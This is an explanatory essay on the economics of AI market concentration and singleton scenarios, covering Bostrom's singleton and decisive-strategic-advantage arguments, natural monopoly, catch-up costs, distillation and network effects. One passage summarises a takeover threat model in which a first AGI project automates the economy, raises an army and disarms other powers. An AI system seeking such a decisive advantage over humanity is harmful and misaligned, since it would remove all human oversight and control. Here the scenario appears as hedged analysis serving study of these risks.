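# Winner-take-all dynamics and singleton scenarios in the economics of AI, and why economists have doubted them

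## What a singleton is, and what it would take to get one

In a winner-take-all market or contest, a small advantage earns nearly all of the reward. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) join the two ideas, expecting one firm, state or AI system to gain a lead that compounds until its holder dominates everyone else. Most economists have ignored or doubted this forecast. Much of it depends on matters economists know well, such as how costs fall with scale and how quickly rivals imitate, but the last step, from wealth to rule, depends on who commands armies and police.

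### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he specified that the agency at the top must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Even a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

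The agency in the definition can be almost anything. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) so powerful that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom even allowed for a singleton with nobody in charge. Suppose that people who follow a certain moral code favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who else does, it is in outsiders' own interest to join, and eventually everyone does. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, the code and its followers together count as the agency.

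So a singleton need not be a tyranny or a monolith. Many independent agents could pursue conflicting aims inside it, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and they or their representatives could set its goals. A machine singleton might confine itself to keeping the peace and go almost unnoticed from day to day. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) also distinguishes a singleton from the capture of the future by a small group, so someone could oppose the capture and still want a singleton.

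The main reason to want a singleton is that any form of it could solve global coordination problems, in which independent parties each act sensibly but produce a result they would all rather avoid. Arms races are the obvious example, and they are costly even when no war follows. Bostrom's other examples include a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the racers are after, an idea from a model by the economist Robin Hanson.

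But relying on a single authority is also dangerous. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, better techniques arrive from abroad, and reformers can copy more successful societies. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so one failure ruins everything. It might also be permanent if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

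Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called the question open but thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not". The historical evidence for it is a trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This evidence is weak, since the trend could just as well level off at a handful of great powers, and the number of sovereign states rose during the twentieth century as empires broke up. Bostrom also argued that reliable lie detection would help a singleton form, while cryptography might hinder one that relied on central control.

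The singleton hypothesis has no deadline and does not specify a route. It would be true if nations agreed to form a world federation after a terrible war three centuries from now. A reader can therefore accept the hypothesis and still think winner-take-all stories about AI are wrong.

### The claim of 2014

The main source of those stories is a narrower claim in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that an intelligence explosion encourages a winner-take-all dynamic. An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Bostrom argued that unless projects collaborate extensively beforehand, one of them is likely to go through the explosion alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces that term to the same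 book, where it means a lead in technology and other assets large enough "to achieve complete world domination".

This argument depends mostly on timing. If the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence takes days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If the climb takes decades, many projects are likely to make it at about the same time. Bostrom considers a case in between, in which a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival sets out on the same path six months later. The leader finishes in month twelve, three months before the rival's AI takes over most of its own improvement. A six-month lead, which would be modest in most industries, is enough for the leader to finish first by a wide margin.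 The example assumes, however, that progress accelerates sharply near the end and that the rival cannot copy what the leader has. Hanson doubted the premise behind all such cases, that one project could innovate faster than the rest of the world put together.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to establish a world government.

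### Three claims under one name

Discussions of AI dominance often conflate three claims. The first is that a single firm will dominate the market for AI. The second is that a single firm or country will produce most of the world's output. This could happen through what the research organisation RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, in which economic feedback widens a lead until rivals can no longer catch up. The third is that a single agency will rule, and only this claim describes a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

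The vocabulary makes it easy to confuse dominating a market with dominating the world. A section of *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) attacks "the singleton fallacy", the belief that one company would become a monopolist by building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, pricing its competitors out and selling access to everyone else. The economist Wim Naudé, who took up the singleton as a topic his profession had neglected, used the word for one superintelligence dominating the planet. His *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also calls the prospect science fiction for now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", which suggests that the two would arrive together.

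A company that monopolizes AI need not be a singleton. If one company sold all the AI in the world and took in a trillion dollars a year, its revenue would be less than one per cent of world output, which is more than a hundred trillion. Its home government would tax its profits and regulate its prices, and could break it up. Even if the company grew until it produced most of the world's output, it would still have buildings on some state's territory and managers whom the police could arrest, and it might have no army despite being far richer than the government.

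A country in the same position would have an army, but so would its rivals, and nuclear arsenals can deter an opponent with a much larger economy. A singleton could also exist without a dominant producer. A world republic could govern a fiercely competitive AI industry, and a state with a weapon its rivals can't counter could rule the world without producing most of any good.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to begin seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold rise would give it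 only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano allowed that if AI research capacity suddenly became the most important resource, the revaluation might raise a company's share of the world's resources from 0.01% to 90%. He considered this unlikely, especially if people expected it.

Bostrom's recent work on governance also distinguishes between succeeding economically and ruling. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes that corporations with shareholders in many countries build AGI within a government-defined framework. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* describes a version in which the host government taxes the profits. The proposal aims partly to reduce the risk of expropriation, which owners need protection from only if someone stronger could take their property. Because the proposal is a design for a future company, it doesn't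 prove how a real one would fare.

Wealth could still turn into rule quickly. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which the board of the first AGI project decides, by default, whom its systems obey. If those systems soon lead to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the entire economy, raise an army and disarm other powers before anyone could respond. Forethought concedes that these steps are speculative. It considers a private company the least likely kind of project to get that far, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government project would not face that obstacle, but other countries could threaten war or withhold components needed to make chips. The scenario depends on speed,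 because a slower rise would give others with armies more time to intervene.

### Increasing returns, spillovers and the frontier

An AI developer's proportional lead grows only if being ahead makes it improve faster than its rivals. If two developers stand at 110 and 100 on some scale of capability and both improve by 20 per cent in a year, they reach 132 and 120, and the leader is still 10 per cent ahead. If the leader improves by 25 per cent instead, it reaches 137.5, nearly 15 per cent above the follower.

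Economists call this property increasing returns. The larger or further ahead a producer is, the cheaper or faster its next gain becomes. Standard theory more often assumes diminishing returns. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, an account of work by the economist W. Brian Arthur, illustrates these with hydroelectric power in Norway. Good sites are limited and each further one costs more to exploit, so hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil. With increasing returns, one competitor can take the whole market. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that it would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". Luck may partly determine which firm that is, so the winner need not have the best product.

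*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the idea to AI systems themselves. It starts from the fact that a program's owner can copy it perfectly at no cost and run it on all available hardware. It argues that even if several transformative AIs appeared at once, differences in their intelligence would probably compound through more computing power and recursive self-improvement, and one might eventually dominate the others. As the arithmetic above shows, this conclusion requires increasing returns that each developer keeps to itself. If progress anywhere speeds up progress everywhere, the whole field accelerates and no developer gets ahead of the others.

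A spillover is the part of one developer's progress that reaches others, and the process is also called diffusion. It happens through copying, sale, publication, staff moves and theft. Describing the field in 2017, Bostrom pointed to conference papers, released source code and the movement of employees and interns between companies. Copying takes time and effort, so an inventor can enjoy a temporary monopoly even when no law protects the idea. But spillovers can easily outweigh a leader's faster research. In the example above, if the follower closes half of the remaining gap by imitation, it ends the year at about 129 against the leader's 137.5. The lead shrinks from 10 per cent to about 7, even though the leader did more of its own research throughout.

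A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. Because the frontier moves, a firm that stops improving its model falls behind even if the model gets no worse. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. It is an unusually complete spillover, because the recipient gets the working product and can skip most of the research.

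### The chain from a small lead to a singleton

High fixed costs, captive customers, a race with a single prize and self-improving AI are alternative ways of widening a lead, and any one of them might be enough if rivals cannot catch up. An economic route to a singleton then needs three further things, all of them: growth to most of the world economy, an organisation that holds together at that size, and control over people with weapons. A sudden military breakthrough could bypass the growth, though it would still have to end in control. In order, the links are these:

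1. Training a frontier model costs so much up front that one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two or more could, a condition known as natural monopoly.
2. Customers stay with the leader, because its product improves as more people use it or because moving to another supplier is costly.
3. Rivals fail to catch up in practice, whether by spending, by copying or by building on open-weight models.
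4. The reward for arriving first is so much larger than the reward for arriving second that followers give up the race.
5. The leader's AI speeds up its own research more than anyone else's, producing a local takeoff: very fast growth in capability inside one project while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was.
6. The lead spreads from AI to goods and services in general, until one firm or country produces most of the world's output.
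7. A single organisation can run an operation of that size without losing to internal friction what it gains from scale.
8. The organisation converts its wealth into power over governments and their armed forces, and can prevent anyone from taking that power back.

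## Fixed costs and the question of natural monopoly

A developer of a frontier model has to spend heavily before it can sell anything. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide its costs into three kinds. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of general data, costs the same however many customers there are. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular application and adds a smaller fixed cost for each one. Inference, or running the finished model, costs a little every time someone uses it. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. By the second quarter of 2026, developing a cutting-edge model cost billions of dollars, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

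### Average cost and price

Call the fixed cost F and the cost of each further unit c. A firm that sells q units then has an average cost of

F/q + c

Suppose the fixed cost F is $10 billion, the marginal cost c is $1, and buyers want 10 billion units. A single firm has an average cost of $2. Two equal firms sell 5 billion units each at an average cost of $3, and three equal firms have an average cost of $4. The total cost rises from $20 billion to $30 billion to $40 billion because each extra firm trains a model that does what the first one already does. This market is therefore a natural monopoly. Its cost function is subadditive, meaning that C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) however total output Q is split between two firms.

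It doesn't follow that one firm will end up with the market. That depends on price, and the classic argument comes from the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose two firms have each spent $10 billion, sell identical products, and break even at a price of $3. If one cuts its price to $2.90, it sells all 10 billion units and takes in $29 billion against costs of $20 billion. The other firm has already spent its $10 billion, so selling at any price above $1 is better than selling nothing, and it undercuts in turn. The cuts stop at $1, where both firms cover their running costs but recover none of F.

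A second firm that foresees this will stay out, leaving the first free to charge well above $2. The same cost structure can therefore lead to ruinous competition or monopoly, so low prices today are weak evidence against monopoly later. Korinek and Vipra thought that prices in late 2024 were close to Bertrand's result. They compared the market with the early digital platforms, which competed at a loss for years until only one or a few survived.

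Bertrand's argument holds only if the products are identical and either firm has the capacity to serve everybody. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, the price of AI services is the sum of a running cost, a congestion premium and a markup. The premium is κ/(1 − Q/Q̄), where Q is what a firm sells, Q̄ is the most its chips can deliver and κ sets the scale. It is five times as high at 90 per cent of capacity as at 50 per cent. A firm whose data centres are full has no reason to cut its price, since it couldn't serve the extra customers.

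The markup exists because buyers have different tastes. It equals 1/(1 − s), where s is the firm's market share. In the example above, with plenty of spare capacity and units chosen so that differences in taste are worth roughly a dollar, two equal firms each add $2 to the running cost of $1 and charge $3, which equals their average cost. Three equal firms would each add $1.50 and charge $2.50, against an average cost of $4. The market can therefore support two firms, even though one could serve it at lower cost. If demand grew tenfold and F stayed at $10 billion, eleven firms could break even.

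### Why growth need not bring more firms

F may not stay at $10 billion, however, for a reason the economist John Sutton explained in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. Technology determines some set-up costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, but firms choose how much to spend on others, such as research and advertising, because buyers reward a better or better-known product. Sutton called these chosen costs endogenous sunk costs. They are sunk because a firm that leaves the market can't recover them, and endogenous because competition determines how large they are. A better or better-known product earns more in a bigger market, so every firm spends more on research and advertising as the market grows. F therefore rises too, and growth doesn't make the room for new entrants that it would if F stayed the same.

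A simple version of Sutton's model gives a number. Buyers look for the best ratio of quality to price. Firms choose their quality, then decide how much to sell, and reaching quality u costs an amount proportional to u^β. New firms enter until another would lose money. The number of firms N then satisfies

N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

N doesn't depend on the size of the market. If β is 3, so that doubling quality multiplies its cost by eight, N is 3.2, so three firms can cover their costs but a fourth can't. Each of the three spends about a tenth of the market's revenue on quality, which is about $10 billion in a market worth $100 billion and about $100 billion in a market worth $1 trillion.

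The market has room for more firms when the cost of quality rises more steeply, because outspending rivals then gains a firm less. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib note that doubling an AI model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power for training. If "several" means a thousandfold, β is about 10 and the market holds six firms. Zhang and Zhang think that usefulness rises faster than technical scores, because an AI model becomes far more valuable once it crosses a threshold such as being able to reason or write code. That would make the quality buyers care about cheaper, and at a β of 1 only two firms remain. Nobody has measured β for AI, and the economic model leaves out copying between firms, but a very wide range of assumptions gives between two and six firms.

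Korinek and Vipra describe the same tension without Sutton's model. The rising cost of the best models reduces the number of developers a market of a given size can support, which they call "a growing force towards natural monopoly". The market is growing too, and they could not tell whether it or the cost would grow faster.

### Compute, data, talent and suppliers

Besides economies of scale, Korinek and Vipra expect large economies of scope, which arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can check code, edit an article and plan a holiday, so a developer that has paid to train it for one industry can enter the next for little more than the price of fine-tuning.

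The inputs also favour large firms. Korinek and Vipra report that developers increased the compute used for frontier systems about fourfold a year over fifteen years, while spending on it roughly tripled each year. They add that good public text is running out, which helps companies with private stores of email, video and social media posts, and that many news sites now block AI developers from collecting their articles. Skilled researchers prefer employers that have plenty of compute and other skilled researchers, so a new firm must pay extra to hire them away from the leaders.

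The data advantage has changed more than the others since 2024. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In their *Minnesota Law Review* essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the scarce input is now a good supply of problems with checkable answers, which engineers can build. Korinek and Vipra had already noted that developers could use compute to generate artificial data. In either case, developers benefit less from owning a large social network and more from having money for engineers and chips.

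Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which one company owns or controls successive stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its own models and puts them into its own office software. Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and then began building competing models, which gave it a motive and a means to disadvantage OpenAI, its customer. A company that controls chips or data could refuse them to rivals, and one that controls popular software could keep rivals' models out of it. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the chipmaker Nvidia then held 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which most developers use. A monopoly in chips could limit competition at every later stage, however many firms train models.

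Integration can also lower prices. When a chipmaker and a model developer each have market power, each adds its own markup and the customer pays both, whereas a merged firm would add only one. Integration can increase competition too, because a company that builds its own supply out of dissatisfaction with its supplier adds a producer to the market. Goldstein and Salib mostly leave integration out of their analysis, but they point out that Google's chips challenge Nvidia's near-monopoly.

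### The cost of following

Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly. They argue first that fixed costs are small relative to the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, a year of inference for ChatGPT's users at about $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. At those figures a second firm could afford to enter, but duplicating the model would raise the combined bill from $6 billion to $7 billion, so one firm could still serve the market more cheaply than two. The $1 billion also leaves out most research. Goldstein and Salib say that frontier developers lose money mainly because they invest so much in research and growth, but in Sutton's account this kind of spending keeps the number of firms down.

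Limited capacity doesn't help their case much either. In their example, a ping-pong ball factory can't meet all the demand, so a second firm might build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. This is a fair description of data centres, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to a new data centre without training it again.

Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that firms that stay slightly behind can spend far less on training. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, a much stronger model, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib concede that this sum omits the research that made such cheap training possible, but reply that OpenAI's figure omits research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's run for about $5 million. The reply works because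 DeepSeek published its methods and released the model. If it had kept them secret, the next firm would have had to pay for the research as well.

They compare AI with a railway whose construction cost halves every eight months. A rival that waited a few years could build a parallel line for very little and compete on price. How much a follower saves by waiting depends on how fast the cost of a given capability falls, and estimates differ widely. Halving every eight months is slightly less than a threefold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

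| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cost of matching a model six months later | Cost of matching it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 58% of the original | 33% |
| 6-fold | 41% | 17% |
| 16-fold | 25% | 6% |
| 60-fold | 13% | 2% |

Goldstein and Salib write that matching the best model six months late is cheap. At the rate of decline they cite, it would still cost nearly 60 per cent as much as the original. The faster rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* would make it cheap, but a commenter objected that a few wasteful models drive that result. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with far less. Developers can also save money by settling for a slightly worse model. If doubling performance takes a thousand times the compute, a model that scores 10 per cent lower needs only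 about 35 per cent as much.

Followers also save by using the leaders' work directly. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this drafting, after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. Followers can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation, copy proven techniques, or wait until specialised training data gets cheaper. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The observed gap between public releases is about seven months. IFP attributes roughly six and a half months of catching up to distillation, though the evidence for that number is thin.

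Followers can't distil the leader's best model if the leader keeps it private. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough to prevent distillation, because customers who use a model for programming can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes.

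Competitors that can cheaply match a leading model limit what its developer can charge, but the model is still expensive to develop. If free equivalents of a $10 billion model appear after six months, its developer has six months to earn most of the $10 billion back. Goldstein and Salib welcome this because brief profits reward innovation and then push the leader to innovate again. But stronger competition could leave too little profit to fund frontier models. They sketch a future in which each of four AI companies takes in $10 trillion a year and keeps about 1 per cent, or $100 billion, because prices barely exceed running costs. If that $100 billion also has to pay for the next model, it limits what each company can spend on research. Very strong competition from followers might therefore reduce the number of companies developing frontier models.

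### Compute or know-how

Whether a rival can enter the market depends on what it lacks. A rich company can buy compute. Money may not be enough to acquire the knowledge of how to train good models, but that knowledge can leak.

In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published unusually direct evidence about the size of its training runs. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that much of the recent growth in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.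 On chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Even at several times that price, the final training run would be a small part of a multi-billion-dollar budget. Korinek and Vipra had suggested that simple extrapolation led towards trillion-dollar models by 2030, and these runs cost far less than that path implies. The disclosure doesn't cover every model, however, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post about it, noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more operations.

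Kaplan's article also compares models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A second report by IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet their scores on an index of overall capability rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these comparisons don't fully separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more spending. But they show that the lower loss a larger pre-training run produces is not enough to put a model ahead.

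Spending alone has not been enough for several companies. Second Thoughts counted only five that had been able to spend billions on a cutting-edge model, and judged that three of them had little to show for it. Anthropic treats its methods as valuable secrets. When it let the nonprofit evaluator METR examine its research, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial interest in attributing its success to skill, but it would gain little from hiding methods that rivals could not use.

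Compute still matters, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, most of which fail. IT之家 reported that McCandlish also described compute as an important foundation of AI research. ChinaTalk, citing the researcher Anson Ho, similarly argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to discover improvements faster than those with more. The main barrier is thus a whole research programme, which needs chips for experiments and people who know which experiments to run. This makes F much larger than the cost of a training run, but also easier to avoid than the cost of a railway, since a follower has to buy its own chips but can often get the idea for free.

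### Few firms

Scale alone should produce a few firms at the frontier, with cheaper followers behind them. *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) argues that the technology itself produces concentration, through increasing returns and control of chips and data centres, which is nearly the opposite of Goldstein and Salib's view. Yet Moggi too expects a small group of firms to dominate chips, cloud computing and foundation models, while many firms build applications on top.

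The number of firms could still fall to one if the cost of staying at the frontier grew faster than the revenue it brought in. In the earlier example, two firms each earned a margin of $2 on 5 billion units, just enough to pay for a $10 billion model. If the next model cost $20 billion and demand did not change, neither could break even, and one would have to leave. If demand doubled as well, both could stay.

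## Network effects, data and lock-in

Customers' choices can also leave a market with one supplier, even when several firms could cover their costs. Economists call this tipping when it begins once a supplier's lead passes some point. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an article on Korinek and Vipra's research, describes network effects as weaker for AI models than for social media, but warns that feedback from user data and the cost of switching suppliers could still tip the market.

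### Arthur's model of adoption

The standard model of how a small lead grows comes from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, a paper that took six years and 14 rewrites to reach print, according to IIASA, the institute where he wrote the first version. People arrive one at a time, choose technology A or technology B, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and nobody can predict the order in which they arrive. Each person's payoff from a technology is

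own taste for it + r × the number of people who have already adopted it

Suppose that everyone values their favourite at 10 more than the alternative, and that r is 1. While neither technology leads by more than 10 adopters, people follow their tastes, and the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads against tails. Once A leads by 11, someone who prefers B loses 10 in taste by choosing A but gains 11 from its larger following, so everybody chooses A from then on. One technology or the other eventually gets that lead, after 121 arrivals on average, and each is equally likely to win.

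Stronger tastes for a technology make it more likely to win but don't guarantee it. If A's admirers valued it at 20 more than B, B would need a lead of 21 to win them over, while A would still need a lead of only 11 to win over B's admirers. A would then take the market about two-thirds of the time.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, technology A starts out worth 10 and gains 1 with each adopter, and technology B starts at 5 but gains 2. The first person takes A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and everyone after that takes A too. After a hundred people, A is worth 110 and B, with no users, is still worth 5. With the same hundred users, B would have been worth 205. A subsidy of just over 5 would have won B its first customer, but winning the next one now takes a subsidy of more than 105.

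Arthur thought the QWERTY keyboard had prevailed in this way. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s to stop his typewriter's type bars from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned on them, and the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this kind of explanation, arguing that economists had modelled network effects badly and applied the idea where it didn't belong.

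The model produces lock-in only if benefits keep growing with adoption. If each technology stopped improving after its eighth adopter, the leader's advantage could never exceed 8, too little to outweigh a taste gap of 10. People would stick with their favourites, and the market would split roughly in half. Arthur noted in the earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that two technologies can share a market once their returns level off.

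Lock-in also depends on people using only one technology. If every newcomer adopted both, their numbers of users would rise together and neither would gain a lead.

Unlike Arthur's adopters, AI customers can also choose again whenever a better model comes out. If last year's users do nothing to improve this year's product, the leader has to win customers again with each generation. Arthur's technologies also have no owners to set prices. A company whose product is worth 15 less to customers than the leader's can win them over by charging 16 less, if it can bear the loss.

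### Direct and indirect network effects

The r in Arthur's formula could stand for several things. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished direct effects from indirect ones. Telephone users benefit directly from one another, because a telephone is more useful when more people have one. When more people buy the same model of computer, its owners benefit indirectly, because a popular model attracts more software.

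Their model shows that expectations can decide the outcome. Suppose two firms can make identical products at no cost, the keenest buyer would pay $10 for a product that nobody else uses, and each dollar off the price brings in another million buyers. Every million users a product has adds $2 to its value, up to $12. If buyers expect both firms to have large networks, each firm sells to 7.3 million people at $7.33, and the expectation proves correct. If buyers expect everyone to choose the first firm, it sells to 11 million people at $11. The second firm can't attract anyone even by giving its product away, because the first firm's network is worth $12 to buyers and its product costs only $11. This expectation also proves correct.

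Compatibility removes the advantage of having a larger network. Katz and Shapiro pointed out that the supply of records for a stereo doesn't depend on how many people own that brand, since every brand plays the same records. The owners of all brands belong to one network. Firms with large networks therefore tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to want it.

A chatbot has almost no direct network effect. Its answer to a tax question is just as good if nobody else uses it. Colleagues may find it easier to share one product, but that favours a single supplier within an office, not across the world.

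The interface through which a company's software sends requests to a model could create an indirect network effect, because a popular interface attracts more programming tools and more engineers who know how to use it. But Narayanan and Kapur observe in *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay on how AI companies might make lasting profits, that routing software lets a customer send the same request to almost any supplier. Tools written for one model therefore often work with its competitors.

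Agent platforms have more potential for network effects. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, such as booking travel. Shops and software companies have more reason to adapt their services to an agent with many users, and users prefer an agent that works with many services. This could favour one company, but if services connect to every agent through an open standard, all agents share the benefit.

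Attempts to create network effects have so far disappointed. Two days after OpenAI opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT, Hagiu (2024) suggested in the lecture *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* that the store might add network effects to the company's data advantage. By 2026, Narayanan and Kapur considered the store a failure and thought that the plugins for Anthropic's Claude added too little to keep customers from leaving.

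A large market share does not by itself show that a market has tipped. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* proposes comparing a market's expected concentration with what it would be without network effects. The difference could be zero even in a market where one company has a very large share because it has the best model this year.

### Data from users

More users also give a developer more data, which it can use to improve its product and attract still more users. This process, often called a data network effect, is closer to learning by doing, in which a producer gets better or cheaper with experience. By a common rule of thumb, a manufacturer's unit cost falls by 10 to 25 per cent each time its cumulative output doubles. A telephone network is valuable because other people are on it now, and it becomes worthless if they leave, whereas a company keeps its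 users' data after they have gone. But the company has to work on the data before it improves anything, and a rival may be able to buy similar data.

Learning from data usually has diminishing returns. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to n^−0.1, where n is the amount of data. Doubling the data then reduces the error rate by about 7 per cent, and ten times as much data reduces it by 21 per cent. Halving the error rate takes 1,024 times as much data. If a follower's model gets 10 per cent of questions wrong, a leader with ten times the data gets 7.9 per cent wrong. Customers may notice the difference, but the follower could make up for it with a better training method or a lower price.

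The last few errors sometimes matter most. The economists Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of driver-assistance systems, where going from 99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy can be worth more than all the earlier gains. On the curve above, that step would take 10²⁰ times as much data, which no company could collect. The need to handle rare cases protects a leader only where errors fall much faster with experience than on that curve, or where customers will pay a lot for a small improvement.

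Hagiu and Wright conclude that customer data gives a company lasting protection from rivals only if the data adds a lot of value, stays relevant and has no good substitute, and if rivals can't copy the improvements it leads to. Nest's data didn't protect its smart thermostat because a thermostat learns its owner's preferences quickly, and competitors' thermostats soon did so just as well. Dragon, the leading speech recognition program, used to improve as it heard more of a particular user's voice. Researchers then trained systems on existing collections of speech, and these needed little or no practice with each speaker, which let many companies enter the market.

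An entrant with less data can also win if it has more left to learn. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms that compete on price in every period while their products improve with use. Suppose the incumbent's product is worth $10 to a customer and has stopped improving, while the entrant's is worth $8 now but will be worth $13 after a year of use. If the incumbent sells at cost, the entrant has to sell at $2 below cost to attract customers in the first year, but can then earn $3 from each of them in every later year. It should accept the initial loss unless it can't raise the money. But when the two firms have equal learning curves and equally good basic products, a firm that wins one period gets further ahead and keeps winning.

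Google's search engine is the best evidence for the loop, because usage gives clear signals about what people were looking for and Google can learn from them automatically. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) uses Google's illegal search monopoly to argue that market power increasingly comes from control over future data, and that regulators miss this when they examine one market at a time. A company that already owns the browser, the office software and the phone can see what users do next in a way that a separate AI developer can't.

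Chatbots get weaker signals, since a user who closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up. In the lecture, Hagiu noted that developers were compensating by asking users to rate answers or choose between two. Business customers have also been reluctant to let developers train on their documents and records. Narayanan and Kapur therefore describe the loop as unrealised, but warn that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start it. *Contested Ground* (2025), a report by an economics consultancy, likewise found that powerful data loops seemed largely absent. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, argues that developers can get the training data they need from open sources or buy it.

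These judgements fit the shift towards training on problems with checkable answers, which engineers can write without any users. Programming agents could make customers more useful for training, because a customer's tests often show whether the code worked. A different feedback loop, AI improving AI research, doesn't depend on customers and could be much stronger.

### Switching costs

A switching cost is what a customer loses by moving to another supplier. It may be the cost of rewriting software or retraining staff, or the loss of what the old product had learned about its user. This loss comes from what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning, and it grows the longer the customer stays. A chatbot that has adapted to one company's documents for a year serves that company better than an equally capable new one would.

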